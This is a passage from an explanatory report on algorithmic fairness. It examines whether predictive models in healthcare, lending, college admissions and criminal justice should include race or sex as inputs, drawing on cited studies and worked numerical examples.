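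Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried this on 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county. Nobody had recorded the offences that police missed, so the researchers simulated those offences. Leaving neighbourhood out of the model improved predictions when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas offend less than others of the same age and record, but worsened predictions when they assumed that these people offend sufficiently more.

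This is consistent with Propositions 2 and 3. A planner with correct beliefs would keep neighbourhood as an input and treat heavy policing as a sign of *lower* risk. But the advice to give the model every informative input, including race, depends on someone being able to correct for bias in the measured outcome. A developer who suspects that the outcome is biased but has no good estimate of the bias cannot rely on that advice.

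### The algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

The best-known real case comes from American healthcare. Health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and they use commercial algorithms to find those patients. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained one such algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

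The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care later cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of illnesses, which the researchers attribute to barriers to care and to how the health system treats Black patients. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold for automatic identification with sicker Black patients below it, until the gap in illness closed. This raised the Black share of those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

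Adding race to this algorithm would probably have done little good. Its cost predictions were already about right for both groups, so race had almost no error to correct. What helped was changing the label. The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, all without race, and looked at the riskiest 3% of patients under each:

| What the model predicts | Black share of riskiest 3% | Share of all costs captured | Share of active chronic conditions captured |
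|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share, but the models differed much less in how well they predicted each outcome. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy could easily have thought the choice of label didn't matter.

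The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Predicting a combination of health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Morse, in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, identifies the manufacturer as Optum and reports that it called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems also use many other data to choose patients. That is a fair point about how the tool works in practice, but the study suggests that doctors' judgement made little difference. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked randomly among patients with similar scores.

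Zanger-Tishler and colleagues later used a synthetic version of the same data to test what a developer could do if cost were the only label available. They removed past costs and demographic variables, including race, and kept current health. The model with fewer inputs found more patients with at least three chronic diseases, and enrolled more Black patients, at every programme size they tried. They removed all these inputs together, so the result does not isolate the effect of removing race.

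### Checks on the outcome

The most useful check is to find a second measure of the outcome of interest. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a subset of people. This subset may be too small to train a model but large enough to compare models with and without a given input. A court might use a survey of self-reported offending, and a hospital could use laboratory results.

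A builder can use a second measure to compare groups at equal scores. In the case of the health algorithm, Black and white patients with the same score had similar costs, which the algorithm was trained to predict, but different levels of illness. The second measure should also be checked, because a count of diagnosed illnesses, for example, may miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also looked at blood tests and blood pressure, and found that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

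*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a test of whether a score predicts the wrong thing. The builder names one or more acceptable outcomes, such as grades or employment after graduation, and an impermissible one, such as race. The builder then calibrates the score separately to each outcome and tests whether it predicts every acceptable outcome better than the impermissible one. In Coston's admissions example, the score passed when the impermissible outcome was gender but not when it was race. Failing to pass is inconclusive, and passing is also limited evidence, because a score can predict arrests better than it predicts race even when the arrests are biased. Using race as an input will probably make the test harder to pass.

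If no second measure exists, the builder can still calculate how much bias would change a conclusion. Fogliato and colleagues did this for COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. They assumed that the records captured all reoffending by Black defendants but missed some by white defendants. If 12% of all white defendants had reoffended without it being recorded, the two groups' true reoffending rates would be equal.

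Under that assumption, at least one of the racial gaps in COMPAS's errors cannot shrink. COMPAS rated 23% of white defendants with no recorded reoffence as high-risk, and failed to flag 48% of those who had one. White defendants fared better than Black defendants on both measures. The gap in false alarms narrows only if COMPAS rated fewer than 23% of the hidden reoffenders as high-risk, whereas the gap in missed reoffenders narrows only if it rated more than 52% of them as high-risk.

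A model's builder should use outside evidence to set the range of bias to assume. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) warns that sensitivity analysis with unrealistic assumptions gives a false sense of security. In the arrest example, if the police catch Black offenders 1.5 times as often as white ones, then Black defendants with risky files are a third more likely to reoffend than white defendants with the same files. If the ratio is 3, they are a third less likely to reoffend. A court that cannot rule out either ratio does not know which group's scores to lower, and it should not treat the racial difference in a race-aware model's scores as a difference in risk.

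## Comparing a race-blind and a race-aware model on the same data

A developer who trusts the outcome data can find out what including race would change by fitting the model twice, once without race and once with it. The effect depends on how the inputs relate to the outcome in each group.

### Fitting and comparing the two models

Both models should use the same training records, the same method and the same other inputs, so that race is the only difference between them. The developer should compare them on people outside the training records, because an extra input almost always improves the fit to those records, even if it doesn't help predict new cases. The race-aware model must also be able to treat an input differently in each group. Some flexible methods do this automatically. With a simple regression, the developer can add terms that combine race with the other inputs or fit a separate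 model for each group.

Four comparisons show most of what matters:

1. Calibration by group. Sort people into bands by score, and compare the average score in each band with the observed rate, separately for each group.
2. Ranking within each group. Check how well each model separates minority applicants who succeed from minority applicants who fail, then do the same for the majority. The usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.
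3. Selection at a common cutoff. Fix the number of places, admit the highest scorers under each model, and count the successes and the people from each group.
4. Selection at group cutoffs. Fix the number of places for each group as well, and count the successes again.

The last comparison holds the racial make-up of the class constant, so any difference in successes comes from how the models rank people within each group.

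Calibration alone is a weak check, as *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* shows with an example from banking. A bank scores applicants by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. If minority and non-minority applicants default at the same rate within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated for both groups. The bank can still use them to turn away creditworthy minority applicants who live in neighbourhoods with high default rates.

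### Slope and level

Race can matter to a prediction in two ways. A *slope difference* means an input has a different meaning in each group, like the ratings from managers who marked all women down. A *level difference* means the input has the same meaning in each group, but one group does worse at equal inputs. On a graph of success against test scores, with a line for each group, a slope difference gives lines of different steepness and a level difference gives parallel lines.

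The earlier college example had an extreme slope difference, since X was a good sign for majority applicants and a bad one for minority applicants. Now keep the majority as it was and give the minority a level difference instead:

| Group | File | Applicants | Share who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | X | 400 | 80% |
| Majority | Y | 400 | 60% |
| Minority | X | 100 | 55% |
| Minority | Y | 100 | 35% |

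In both groups, applicants with X succeed 20 percentage points more often than applicants with Y. Minority applicants succeed 25 percentage points less often than majority applicants with the same file.

A race-blind model gives everyone with X a score of 0.75 and everyone with Y a score of 0.55. The college has 500 places and admits all the applicants with X, 400 from the majority and 100 from the minority. Of these, 375 succeed. A race-aware model ranks majority applicants with X first (0.80), followed by majority applicants with Y (0.60), minority applicants with X (0.55) and minority applicants with Y (0.35). The college now gives its last 100 places to majority applicants with Y instead of minority applicants with X. As a result, 380 of the admitted students succeed, and none are from the minority.

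If the college reserves 100 places for minority applicants, the two models choose the same people, because both rank minority applicants with X above those with Y. The four comparisons tell the two examples apart:

| | Slope difference: blind | Slope difference: aware | Level difference: blind | Level difference: aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score minus true rate, minority X | +24 points | 0 | +20 points | 0 |
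| Score minus true rate, minority Y | −8 points | 0 | +20 points | 0 |
| AUC among minority applicants | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Common cutoff: minority students | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Common cutoff: successes | 370 | 390 | 375 | 380 |
| 100 minority places: successes | 370 | 390 | 375 | 375 |

Including race improves the ranking of minority applicants only in the example where the slopes differ. Checking calibration alone would not reveal this difference between the examples, because the blind model is miscalibrated for the minority in both. A group that does worse at equal inputs can gain from a race-aware model only if the model reorders applicants within the group or the decision-maker sets separate cutoffs.

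Selection rates can also hide a slope difference. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) describes a hypothetical group that steers its most talented students into science and engineering and its less talented ones into finance, while everyone else does the reverse. An employer unaware of this that looks for people with a background in economics may hire equal proportions of both groups, but it will hire the less talented members of the first.

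Some level differences favour the protected group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* plots reoffending in Broward County, Florida, against scores from COMPAS, which did not take sex into account. Women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, and the gap was about two points across the range of scores. Adding sex to the model would therefore help women even if the cutoff were the same for both sexes. Because the gap is steady, a court could do nearly as well by keeping the scores and setting the women's cutoff two points higher.

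When the level difference goes against the minority, leaving race out works as a hidden preference for that group. In the welfare model of Rambachan and colleagues, a planner who gave minority successes any weight between about 1.09 and 2.29 would admit the same class as the blind model in the level example. A college that uses the blind model admits that class without anyone choosing a weight. A college that wants minority students but must use the same cutoff for everyone therefore has a good reason to leave race out, which limits the 2018 advice.

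A stronger objection to blind models is that they can do worse on both diversity and academic success. The 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* considers colleges that value both academic preparation and diversity, in whatever proportion. It proves that common formal definitions of fairness almost always lead to policies that all such colleges would reject in favour of some alternative. The blind class in the slope example has this defect, since separate cutoffs and race-aware scores would give the college more minority students and more successes. The blind class in the level example does not, because no other class with at least 100 minority students has more than 375 expected successes. Exactly parallel lines are rare in real data, but nearly parallel ones may not be, and when the lines are nearly parallel a blind ranking does only slightly worse.

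### When race stands in for a missing input

A level difference often means that the model lacks some input. Suppose 80% of majority applicants in the level example write strong essays and only 30% of minority applicants do, perhaps because they went to worse schools. Applicants with X succeed 90% of the time if their essay is strong and 40% if it is weak. Applicants with Y succeed 70% of the time if their essay is strong and 20% if it is weak. Race makes no difference to the chance of success among applicants with the same file and essay quality, but these assumptions still reproduce the table exactly. For example, majority applicants with X succeed 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% of the time.

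Race adds nothing to a college's predictions if the college reads the essays. If it ignores them, race helps predict how strong an applicant's essay is, so the college has a reason to score minority applicants lower. The 30 minority applicants with X and a strong essay have a 90% chance of success, but the race-aware model without essays gives them a 55% chance, and the college rejects them.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove a general version of this. They assume that the disadvantaged group has a smaller share of the applicants with better prospects. They also assume that race is irrelevant once all the facts about an applicant are known, so a decision-maker who has those facts and cares only about productivity has no reason to consider race. The decision-maker then simplifies by putting applicants who differ in some respect into the same category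 and giving them all the category's average score. If the simplified model ignores race, adding race always makes the admitted class more productive on average and reduces the disadvantaged group's share of it.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's other main result is that any simple model, meaning one that uses only some of the facts about each applicant, can be changed to raise both productivity and the disadvantaged group's share of admissions. The easiest case is a college that treats all applicants alike and admits by lottery. It could first admit the disadvantaged applicants with the best records, which would raise both measures because these applicants are better than average and all belong to the disadvantaged group. For simple models that distinguish among applicants, they show that a similar change is always possible, though it may mean moving weak majority applicants down instead.

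Adding the missing input alone does not guarantee both gains. If the college in the example reads essays and uses one cutoff, it gets 420 successes but only about 43 minority students, whereas the blind model without essays gave 375 successes and 100 minority students. If it reads essays and reserves 100 places for minority students, it gets 408 successes. Both results are better for the college and for the minority than adding race without essays, which gave 380 successes and no minority students.

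Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a similar effect in a field experiment on "ban-the-box" rules, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after the rules took effect, possibly because employers who could no longer see an applicant's record began to guess it from race.

So a developer who finds a level difference should look for the missing input before adding race. This will not always work, because the input may be expensive to collect or impossible to measure. The difference may also come from how people treat the group, in which case nothing in an applicant's file would capture it.

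If the comparison shows that race adds nothing to the predictions, the developer can safely leave it out. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* notes that the developer could then train the model on white men alone, given enough records, and it would work for everyone. The demand for representative training data is therefore in some tension with the demand for race-blind models, since representative data matter most when race does help predict the outcome.

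### Guessing race from the other inputs

A race-blind model can improve its predictions by using other inputs to infer race, whenever race would help. Ashurst and colleagues prove that supplying the attribute removes this incentive, provided that developers train the model with a standard measure of error such as squared error. The best model under such a measure predicts, for each combination of inputs, the average outcome of people with those inputs. If race is one of the inputs, averaging the predictions over a racial group gives

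average prediction for the group = average measured outcome for the group.

When the model includes race, the gap between groups in its predictions equals the gap in the records. Without race, the predicted gap can be larger, as in the music course, where women and men did equally well but women got lower predictions.

A blind model can also understate the difference between groups. In the level example, its average score is 0.65 for both groups, while the true success rates are 70% and 45%. Adding race creates a 25-point gap between the groups' average scores. The theorem is therefore a reason to include race when a blind model exaggerates a difference, but it offers no reassurance to a group whose disadvantage the blind model was hiding.

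Ashurst and colleagues also tried to find out how common exaggerated gaps are. They generated 1,000 random models that lacked the attribute, though it would have been informative. In 16% of them, the gap in the predictions exceeded the gap in the outcomes by more than 0.01. These were artificial models with six variables, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in lending or medicine, but it suggests that a missing attribute doesn't always exaggerate the gap.

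The guarantee also applies only to the scores, and may not hold for decisions made by applying a cutoff to them. Suppose 80% of men and 20% of women have maths degrees, and the rest have statistics degrees. Suppose also that 51% of mathematicians and 49% of statisticians pass a hiring test. The pass rate is then 1.2 percentage points higher for men than for women. An employer who accepts everyone with a predicted chance of passing above 50% accepts all the mathematicians and none of the statisticians, and therefore 80% of men and 20% of women. Including gender in the model would not help, because it does not improve the prediction here.

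### The trade-off between accuracy and equal errors

Some decision-makers care less about who gets selected than about whether the model is equally accurate for each group. Liang and colleagues study this case with what they call a fairness-accuracy frontier. It is made up of pairs of error rates, one for each group, that some model could achieve with the available inputs. A pair is on the frontier if no other achievable pair reduces the first group's error, the second group's error or the gap between them without increasing another of the three. The choice among pairs on the frontier depends on how much the decision-maker cares about equality.

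If race is an input, every model on the frontier predicts as accurately as possible for the group with the higher error. The only remaining choice is whether to make predictions worse for the other group to narrow the gap between their errors.

The case is harder when a regulator controls the inputs but somebody else, who cares only about accuracy, builds the model. Suppose half the patients in each of two groups need treatment, and a medical test is always right for group R but right only 60% of the time for group B. Without the test, the hospital errs on 50% of patients in both groups. With it, the error rate falls to zero for R and 40% for B. A regulator who cares only about equality would ban the test. If the regulator can use group membership, it can instead give the hospital the full result for B and a less accurate one for R, so that both groups have an error rate of 40%. Both groups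 do better than under a ban, but R does far worse than if the test were allowed, and many people would reject an aim that recommends this.

In the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2026, Liang and colleagues call inputs that are not group-balanced "group-skewed", because one group has the lower error under both groups' best models. They show that a ban on group identity can be justified only when the inputs are group-skewed. This result compares the ban with the best possible disclosure, which may be partial or blurred, as in the example. It does not extend to a regulator who must either allow race outright or forbid it.

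A developer can check for skew with little extra work by fitting one model to each group and testing both models on both groups. Liang and colleagues did this with the hospital data from the study of the algorithm that predicted costs, but their models predicted which patients would have more than six active chronic illnesses. The model fitted to Black patients made errors on 4.2% of Black patients and 1.9% of white patients. The model fitted to white patients made errors on 4.9% of Black patients and 1.8% of white patients. Both models made fewer errors on white patients, so the data are skewed towards them. In a second dataset, on whether diabetes patients would return to hospital, the models fitted to men and to women both had error rates of about 39% for each sex.

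The skew in the hospital data may reflect the measure more than the model. Predicting that nobody will be seriously ill gives error rates of about 6% for Black patients and 2% for white patients, because serious illness is more common among the Black patients. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* argues that error rates will generally differ between groups whose risks differ, even if the model estimates everybody's risk correctly. Making predictions worse for both groups to close such a gap seems hard to defend.

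A regulator or litigant applying the framework has to allow for chance. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) provides statistical tests of whether excluding an input entirely is optimal, whether a given algorithm lies on the frontier, and how far it is from the fairest point.

Liang and colleagues also find that if group identity is available, banning any other input that could change decisions in both groups makes every designer worse off. If group identity is unavailable, a designer who cares enough about equality may want to ban other useful inputs. A college that cannot consider race may therefore have a reason to stop considering test scores.

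### Groups that get worse predictions

In practice, a race-aware model can be worse for some groups than the blind model, most simply when it cannot fit a different slope for each race. Suppose the developer in the slope example fits a linear model and adds only a single term for race, which shifts every minority score by the same amount. The best such model scores minority applicants at 0.66 with X and 0.54 with Y, eight points below the blind scores. Their true success rates are 50% and 70%. The new model therefore underrates minority applicants with Y even more than the blind model did, and the college admits the same 500 people as before. A developer who stopped there would wrongly conclude that including race makes no difference to admissions.

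In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) found such harm in real medical data. They propose two conditions for using a group attribute. Each group should get predictions at least as accurate as those from a model without the attribute, and no group should get more accurate predictions if the model treated its members as belonging to another group. Checking both conditions requires only one additional model, the blind one.

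One of their models screens for sleep apnoea. Adding terms for sex and age group cut its overall error on the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%, and its error for women under 30 from 38.1% to 26.8%. But error rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60, and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. The researchers saw the same kind of harm on test data. In four of six clinical datasets, the usual method of adding one term per attribute to a logistic regression significantly raised the error of at least one group, or gave a group worse predictions than it would have received if labelled as another group.

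The researchers also tested race and sex in a model that predicts death among 2,066 intensive-care patients with kidney injury. Including them reduced overall error by 1.4 percentage points, to 27.1%, but increased it by 2.7 points for Black men and by 1.9 points for men whose race the data listed as "other". Error for this last group would have been 5.6 points lower if they had reported any other race. Error fell by 3.5 points for Black women, but the model was still wrong about them 55.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. If the researchers held back a fifth of the patients for testing, as they did elsewhere, these figures come from about 413 people divided among six groups, so the exact sizes are unreliable.

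Fitting a separate model for each group lets the slope of every input differ between groups, but leaves each model with fewer records. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that separate models removed all the harm in one heart dataset and raised error for HIV-positive patients over 30 in another dataset. They also derive a bound on how large a group must be before we can rely on a gain seen in training to hold for new people. Apart from a slowly growing term, the required size is inversely proportional to the square of the gain, so confirming a gain half as large takes about four times as many people.

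Small samples also limit the four comparisons. If a score band contains 100 minority applicants and half of them succeed, the margin of error on the success rate is about 10 percentage points either way. With 1,000 applicants, it is about 3 points. A developer with 100 people per band could detect the 20-point miscalibration in the level example but not a 5-point one, and should report the margins along with the results. Developers often compromise by letting a group's pattern in the model differ from the overall pattern only as far as the data support.

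Suriyakumar and colleagues think a clinical model should include race only if there is evidence of a gain. Their simplest remedy for harm is to give each group the scores of whichever model predicts best for it, which may be the race-blind one. A hospital that does this still uses race, because it must know a patient's race to choose the model.

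## What the comparison has shown in lending, education and criminal justice

In lending, education and criminal justice, researchers have compared models with and without race or sex, or made similar comparisons. Including the attribute changed overall accuracy very little wherever they measured it. The effects on particular groups were sometimes much larger, and they did not always favour the group the law is meant to protect.

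### A test based on profit

The most detailed evidence comes from Coots and colleagues' audit of the online loan platform. They had the repayment records of 79,251 three-year personal loans made in 2019 and every variable the platform's model used. They examined the platform's profits first, then its risk estimates.

The idea comes from the economist Gary Becker. A lender that judges risk correctly charges risky borrowers more, and the extra interest makes up for the extra defaults, so loans to every group should earn about the same return. If loans to one group earn more, the lender is probably charging that group too much for its risk.

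Coots and colleagues measure the return by the annualized internal rate of return, which is the yearly interest rate at which the repayments, discounted to the day of the loan, equal the amount lent. Suppose a lender makes 100 loans of $1,000, each due after a year with 8% interest. If everyone pays, the return is 8%. If five borrowers pay nothing, the lender collects $102,600 and the return drops to 2.6%. To get back to 8%, the lender would have to charge this group about 13.7% interest.

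On the platform, loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8% a year, while loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%. Loans to women returned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%. Relative to risk, interest rates were therefore low for Black borrowers and high for women.

Default rates are simpler to compare than returns, but they can mislead. A lender might know everyone's risk of default exactly and lend to anybody whose risk is below 10%. If most approved borrowers in one group have a risk of 2% and most in another have a risk of 8%, the second group will default far more often, even though the lender held everyone to the same standard. Economists call this inframarginality. Comparing returns largely avoids the problem, because the interest rate is supposed to adjust to each borrower's risk.

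Coots and colleagues also checked two innocent explanations for the gaps. The first was that a cautious lender might accept lower returns from safer borrowers. The platform did aim for higher returns on riskier loans, but Black borrowers and men were among the riskiest groups, so loans to them should have earned slightly more than average. The second was that Black borrowers and men were better at turning down bad offers. To test this, they used applications from 2021 to 2023 to estimate what would have happened if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first asked for, and the gaps remained. This estimate is less certain because it extrapolates from people who took loans to people who did not.

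A profit test covers only the pricing of loans that a lender makes. A lender that turned away minority applicants at random but priced its loans fairly would pass the test.

### What race and gender changed in the loan model

The platform withheld its own risk scores, so Coots and colleagues built two models from the same variables, one blind to race and gender and one that also used both, estimated from applicants' names. The blind model's predictions matched the default rates of white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers, and of men. It clearly underestimated default risk for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women.

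The platform's interest rates suggest that its own model made the same errors. Among borrowers charged the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men. An auditor who cannot see a lender's scores could make the same comparison.

Adding race and gender restored calibration for every group, but the AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, well within the margin of error. The AUC compares defaulters with repayers across the whole population, so shifting the scores of one fairly small group by a few points has little effect on it. A developer who looked only at the AUC would conclude that adding race and gender made no difference.

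With the model that included race, approvals fell by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and 0.5 points for men, and rose by 1.5 points for women and about 1 point for the other racial groups. The average interest rate rose by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men, and barely changed for anyone else. These effects are simulated because US lending law does not allow such a model.

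This resembles the level difference in the earlier college example, where one group did worse than another at equal inputs. The model may be missing something that affects repayment. Coots and colleagues suggest that borrowers with the same income may differ in whether friends and relatives can help them through a bad month, but they stress that this is one of many possible explanations. The 2018 argument depends on whether race improved the ranking of Black applicants relative to one another, which the overall AUC does not measure.

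The more accurate model makes it easier for women to get loans but harder for Black applicants. Suppose a lender rejects anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 15%, and the blind model gives a Black applicant a score of 14% when people like her actually default 17% of the time. The aware model corrects this error, which puts her above the cutoff, so the lender rejects her.

She may not be worse off, since *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* points out that borrowers bear much of the cost of default themselves, through fees, penalties and damaged credit. But 83% of applicants like her would have repaid. If the platform's cutoff is near this level, most of the Black applicants the aware model newly rejects would have repaid too, and the correction only harms those who would have.

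Coots and colleagues expect other audits to find similar patterns, though not necessarily of the same size. They cite studies in which consumer credit scores understated the risk of lending to Black borrowers, business credit scores understated the risk of lending to minority owners, and credit scores overstated the risk of lending to women in the subprime loan market.

### Other evidence from lending

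Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, reached a similar conclusion about gender using public data from a global online lender. They simulated three kinds of law (summarized in Ovchinnikov 2022). The first allows the lender to collect applicants' gender and use it in the model, the second allows it to collect gender but not use it as an input, and the third forbids both. Laws that prohibited the use of gender, as in the US, substantially increased discrimination and slightly reduced the lender's profit.

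In a traditional statistical model such as logistic regression, leaving out gender distorts the weights on the remaining inputs. In machine-learning models, Kelley and colleagues trace the harm to the training procedure, which constructs and selects different inputs when gender is left out. Some of the harm can therefore be undone without giving the model gender as an input. Balancing the numbers of men and women in the training data reduced discrimination, and so did taking gender into account when choosing the model's settings, though the loss of accuracy and profit varied. A lender needs to know, or at least estimate, applicants' gender to do either.

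The evidence on race in mortgage lending is weaker. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) wanted to help lenders find models that perform as well as their current ones but do less harm to protected groups. They fitted five common types of model to US mortgage applications from 2021, with and without race. Including race hardly changed accuracy for three of them. It slightly improved accuracy for random forests, which average many decision trees, and had erratic effects on single decision trees.

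Samad and colleagues then imagined a lender with $1 billion that approves the applicants with the best scores until the money runs out. Models that included race generally produced a higher expected value of loans and often denied fewer Black applicants. This looks like the reverse of the result on the loan platform, where including race reduced approvals of Black applicants.

The models in the two studies predict different outcomes, however. The mortgage data record whether the lender approved each application, but not whether the loan was repaid. Samad and colleagues therefore assume that every approved loan was repaid and that every rejected applicant would have defaulted. If lenders in 2021 unfairly rejected some Black applicants, the models were trained to treat those rejections as defaults. The study shows that race can change how well a model predicts lenders' decisions and which applicants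 it favours. It does not test whether race helps to predict repayment, so it is not a good reason to doubt the result from the loan platform.

### Predicting who will drop out of college

Colleges use predictive models to find students who may need help to stay. In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) tested such models on the records of 93,457 students on campus and 24,198 in online degree programmes at a large US public university. The models used a student's background and first-term results to predict whether the student would return the following autumn. The aware version added gender, financial need, whether the student was in the first generation of their family to attend college, and whether they belonged to an under-represented minority, meaning anyone not white or Asian.

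The researchers trained the models on earlier cohorts and tested them on students who entered in autumn 2018, much as a college would use them. Adding the four attributes raised accuracy from 75.6% to 75.8% for online students and left it at 83.9% for students on campus. Neither model was very useful on campus, where a prediction that nobody drops out would have been right 83.1% of the time. Adding the attributes did not significantly change the gaps between groups in accuracy or in either kind of error.

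Adding the protected attributes seems to have made little difference mainly because they had little to do with dropping out at this university. Even all together, with no other inputs in the model, they explained almost none of the variation. Another possible explanation is that the other inputs already revealed the attributes, but Yu and colleagues found this plausible only for gender. They think the attributes might matter more where the gaps between groups are larger.

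The aware model slightly changed which students ranked as most at risk of dropping out. On campus, it moved first-generation students down the list by 62 places on average and other students up by 27, shifts of less than half a percent on a list of 14,275 names. Among online students, those with high financial need moved down 60 places and the rest moved up 105, on a list of 6,939. Groups with higher dropout rates generally moved down, plausibly because their students were a little more likely to stay than their academic records suggested.

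Yu and colleagues count this as a slight improvement in fairness and recommend including the attributes. That makes sense if a high score stigmatizes students. But the model is meant to direct help to students at risk, so moving first-generation students down the list also makes them slightly less likely to hear from an adviser. With effects this small, a college could reasonably decide either way. Suriyakumar and colleagues advise including an attribute only where it brings a gain, and a college that followed their advice would leave these attributes out.

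### Removing race from an admissions ranking

In June 2023, the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious college admissions, and colleges that had used race to rank applicants had to stop. Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024), in *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, estimated the effect using four years of applications to a selective, engineering-focused American university. Their algorithm sets the order in which staff review applications. The order can matter a good deal because staff fill places as they read, so the class may already be full when they reach a strong applicant's file.

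Removing race made the top-ranked pool less diverse without meaningfully raising its academic merit. This appears to fit the 2018 argument and the exercise with American students, in which a race-aware model admitted more Black students at the same standard of grades, but the reason is probably different. A ranking of this kind typically scores applicants by their predicted chance of *admission*. In *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests*, Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims (2023) trained such a model on an admissions office's past decisions, and its choices matched the demographic make-up of the last admitted class.

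When past decisions favoured some groups, a model that uses race can learn and repeat that preference. *Racial Preferences at a Texas Medical School* (Puelz, 2026) reports that, among more than 11,000 applications for 2021 and 2022, Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely to get in than white and Asian applicants with similar academic results. A model that used race and was trained on those decisions would favour Black and Hispanic applicants whether or not race helped to predict performance at medical school.

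The admissions study is better evidence about affirmative action than about prediction. It suggests that the preference built into the old ranking reduced academic merit only slightly, but it does not show that the race-blind ranking misjudged anyone's ability.

Lee and Harvey's team also looked at how far an applicant's rank depends on chance in the modelling, such as which past applications are in the training data. Under any one policy, at most 9% of applicants were consistently in the top 20%, so fewer than half of those places were secure. Removing race made the outcome more arbitrary for most applicants. The final class may vary less than the ranking. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), which describes a field experiment at the same university, admissions officers still make the decisions and consider essays, recommendation letters and other material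 that the model does not capture.

A college that cannot use race in admissions may seek a diverse class in other ways. Zitzewitz (2025) studied an example in *The Academic Consequences of Affirmative Action Bans Combined with Diversity Targets*. In 2006, the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) was under a state ban on affirmative action and faced protests over how few Black students it enrolled. It redesigned its admissions process, and the share of under-represented minorities among admitted students rose by about 3 percentage points.

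Most of the change, however, took place within racial groups. Since UCLA could not favour minority applicants directly, it favoured applicants of every race who resembled minority applicants. Lipton and colleagues had predicted this drawback of pursuing a racial balance without using race, which is that such rules reorder people within each group for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

### Sex and race in scores for reoffending

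In criminal justice, the clearest case for including a protected attribute concerns sex. In the Florida data on COMPAS described earlier, fewer than 50% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* argues that a court using sex-neutral scores would detain relatively low-risk women and release higher-risk men. If the scores accounted for sex, the court could detain fewer people and prevent the same amount of crime. Some judges reportedly make a rough mental correction by discounting women's scores.

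Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis argued that the use of gender in a risk assessment at his sentencing violated his right to due process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that if including gender makes the assessment more accurate, it "serves the interests of institutions and defendants, rather than a discriminatory purpose." The court did not decide whether the practice violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because Loomis had not raised that claim.

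The court's reasoning is somewhat incomplete. If sex-neutral scores are right on average and too high for women, they must be too low for men. Including sex therefore raises the scores of men like Loomis, who did not benefit from the added accuracy, though defendants as a whole may. The case for sex-specific scores also relies on records of reoffending. If the police are less likely to arrest a woman than a man for the same offence, some of the recorded difference between the sexes is label bias.

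In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) analyzed COMPAS data with three statistical methods meant to isolate the effect of race from that of other characteristics. They found that Black people received risk scores 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people, and Hispanic people scores 5% to 9% higher. COMPAS does not take race as an input, so any effect of race must come through other inputs. The public dataset lacks some of those inputs, so it is hard to be sure that the people compared were similar.

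Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also trained a standard model on the data and found that it widened the gap. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be rated high-risk in the original data, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. They attribute this to the use of rearrest, a biased outcome, which leads a model to treat traits associated with being Black as signs of danger. Some of the widening may instead come from sorting people into "high" and "low" with a cutoff, which can exaggerate a difference between groups, as in the earlier example of the hiring test.

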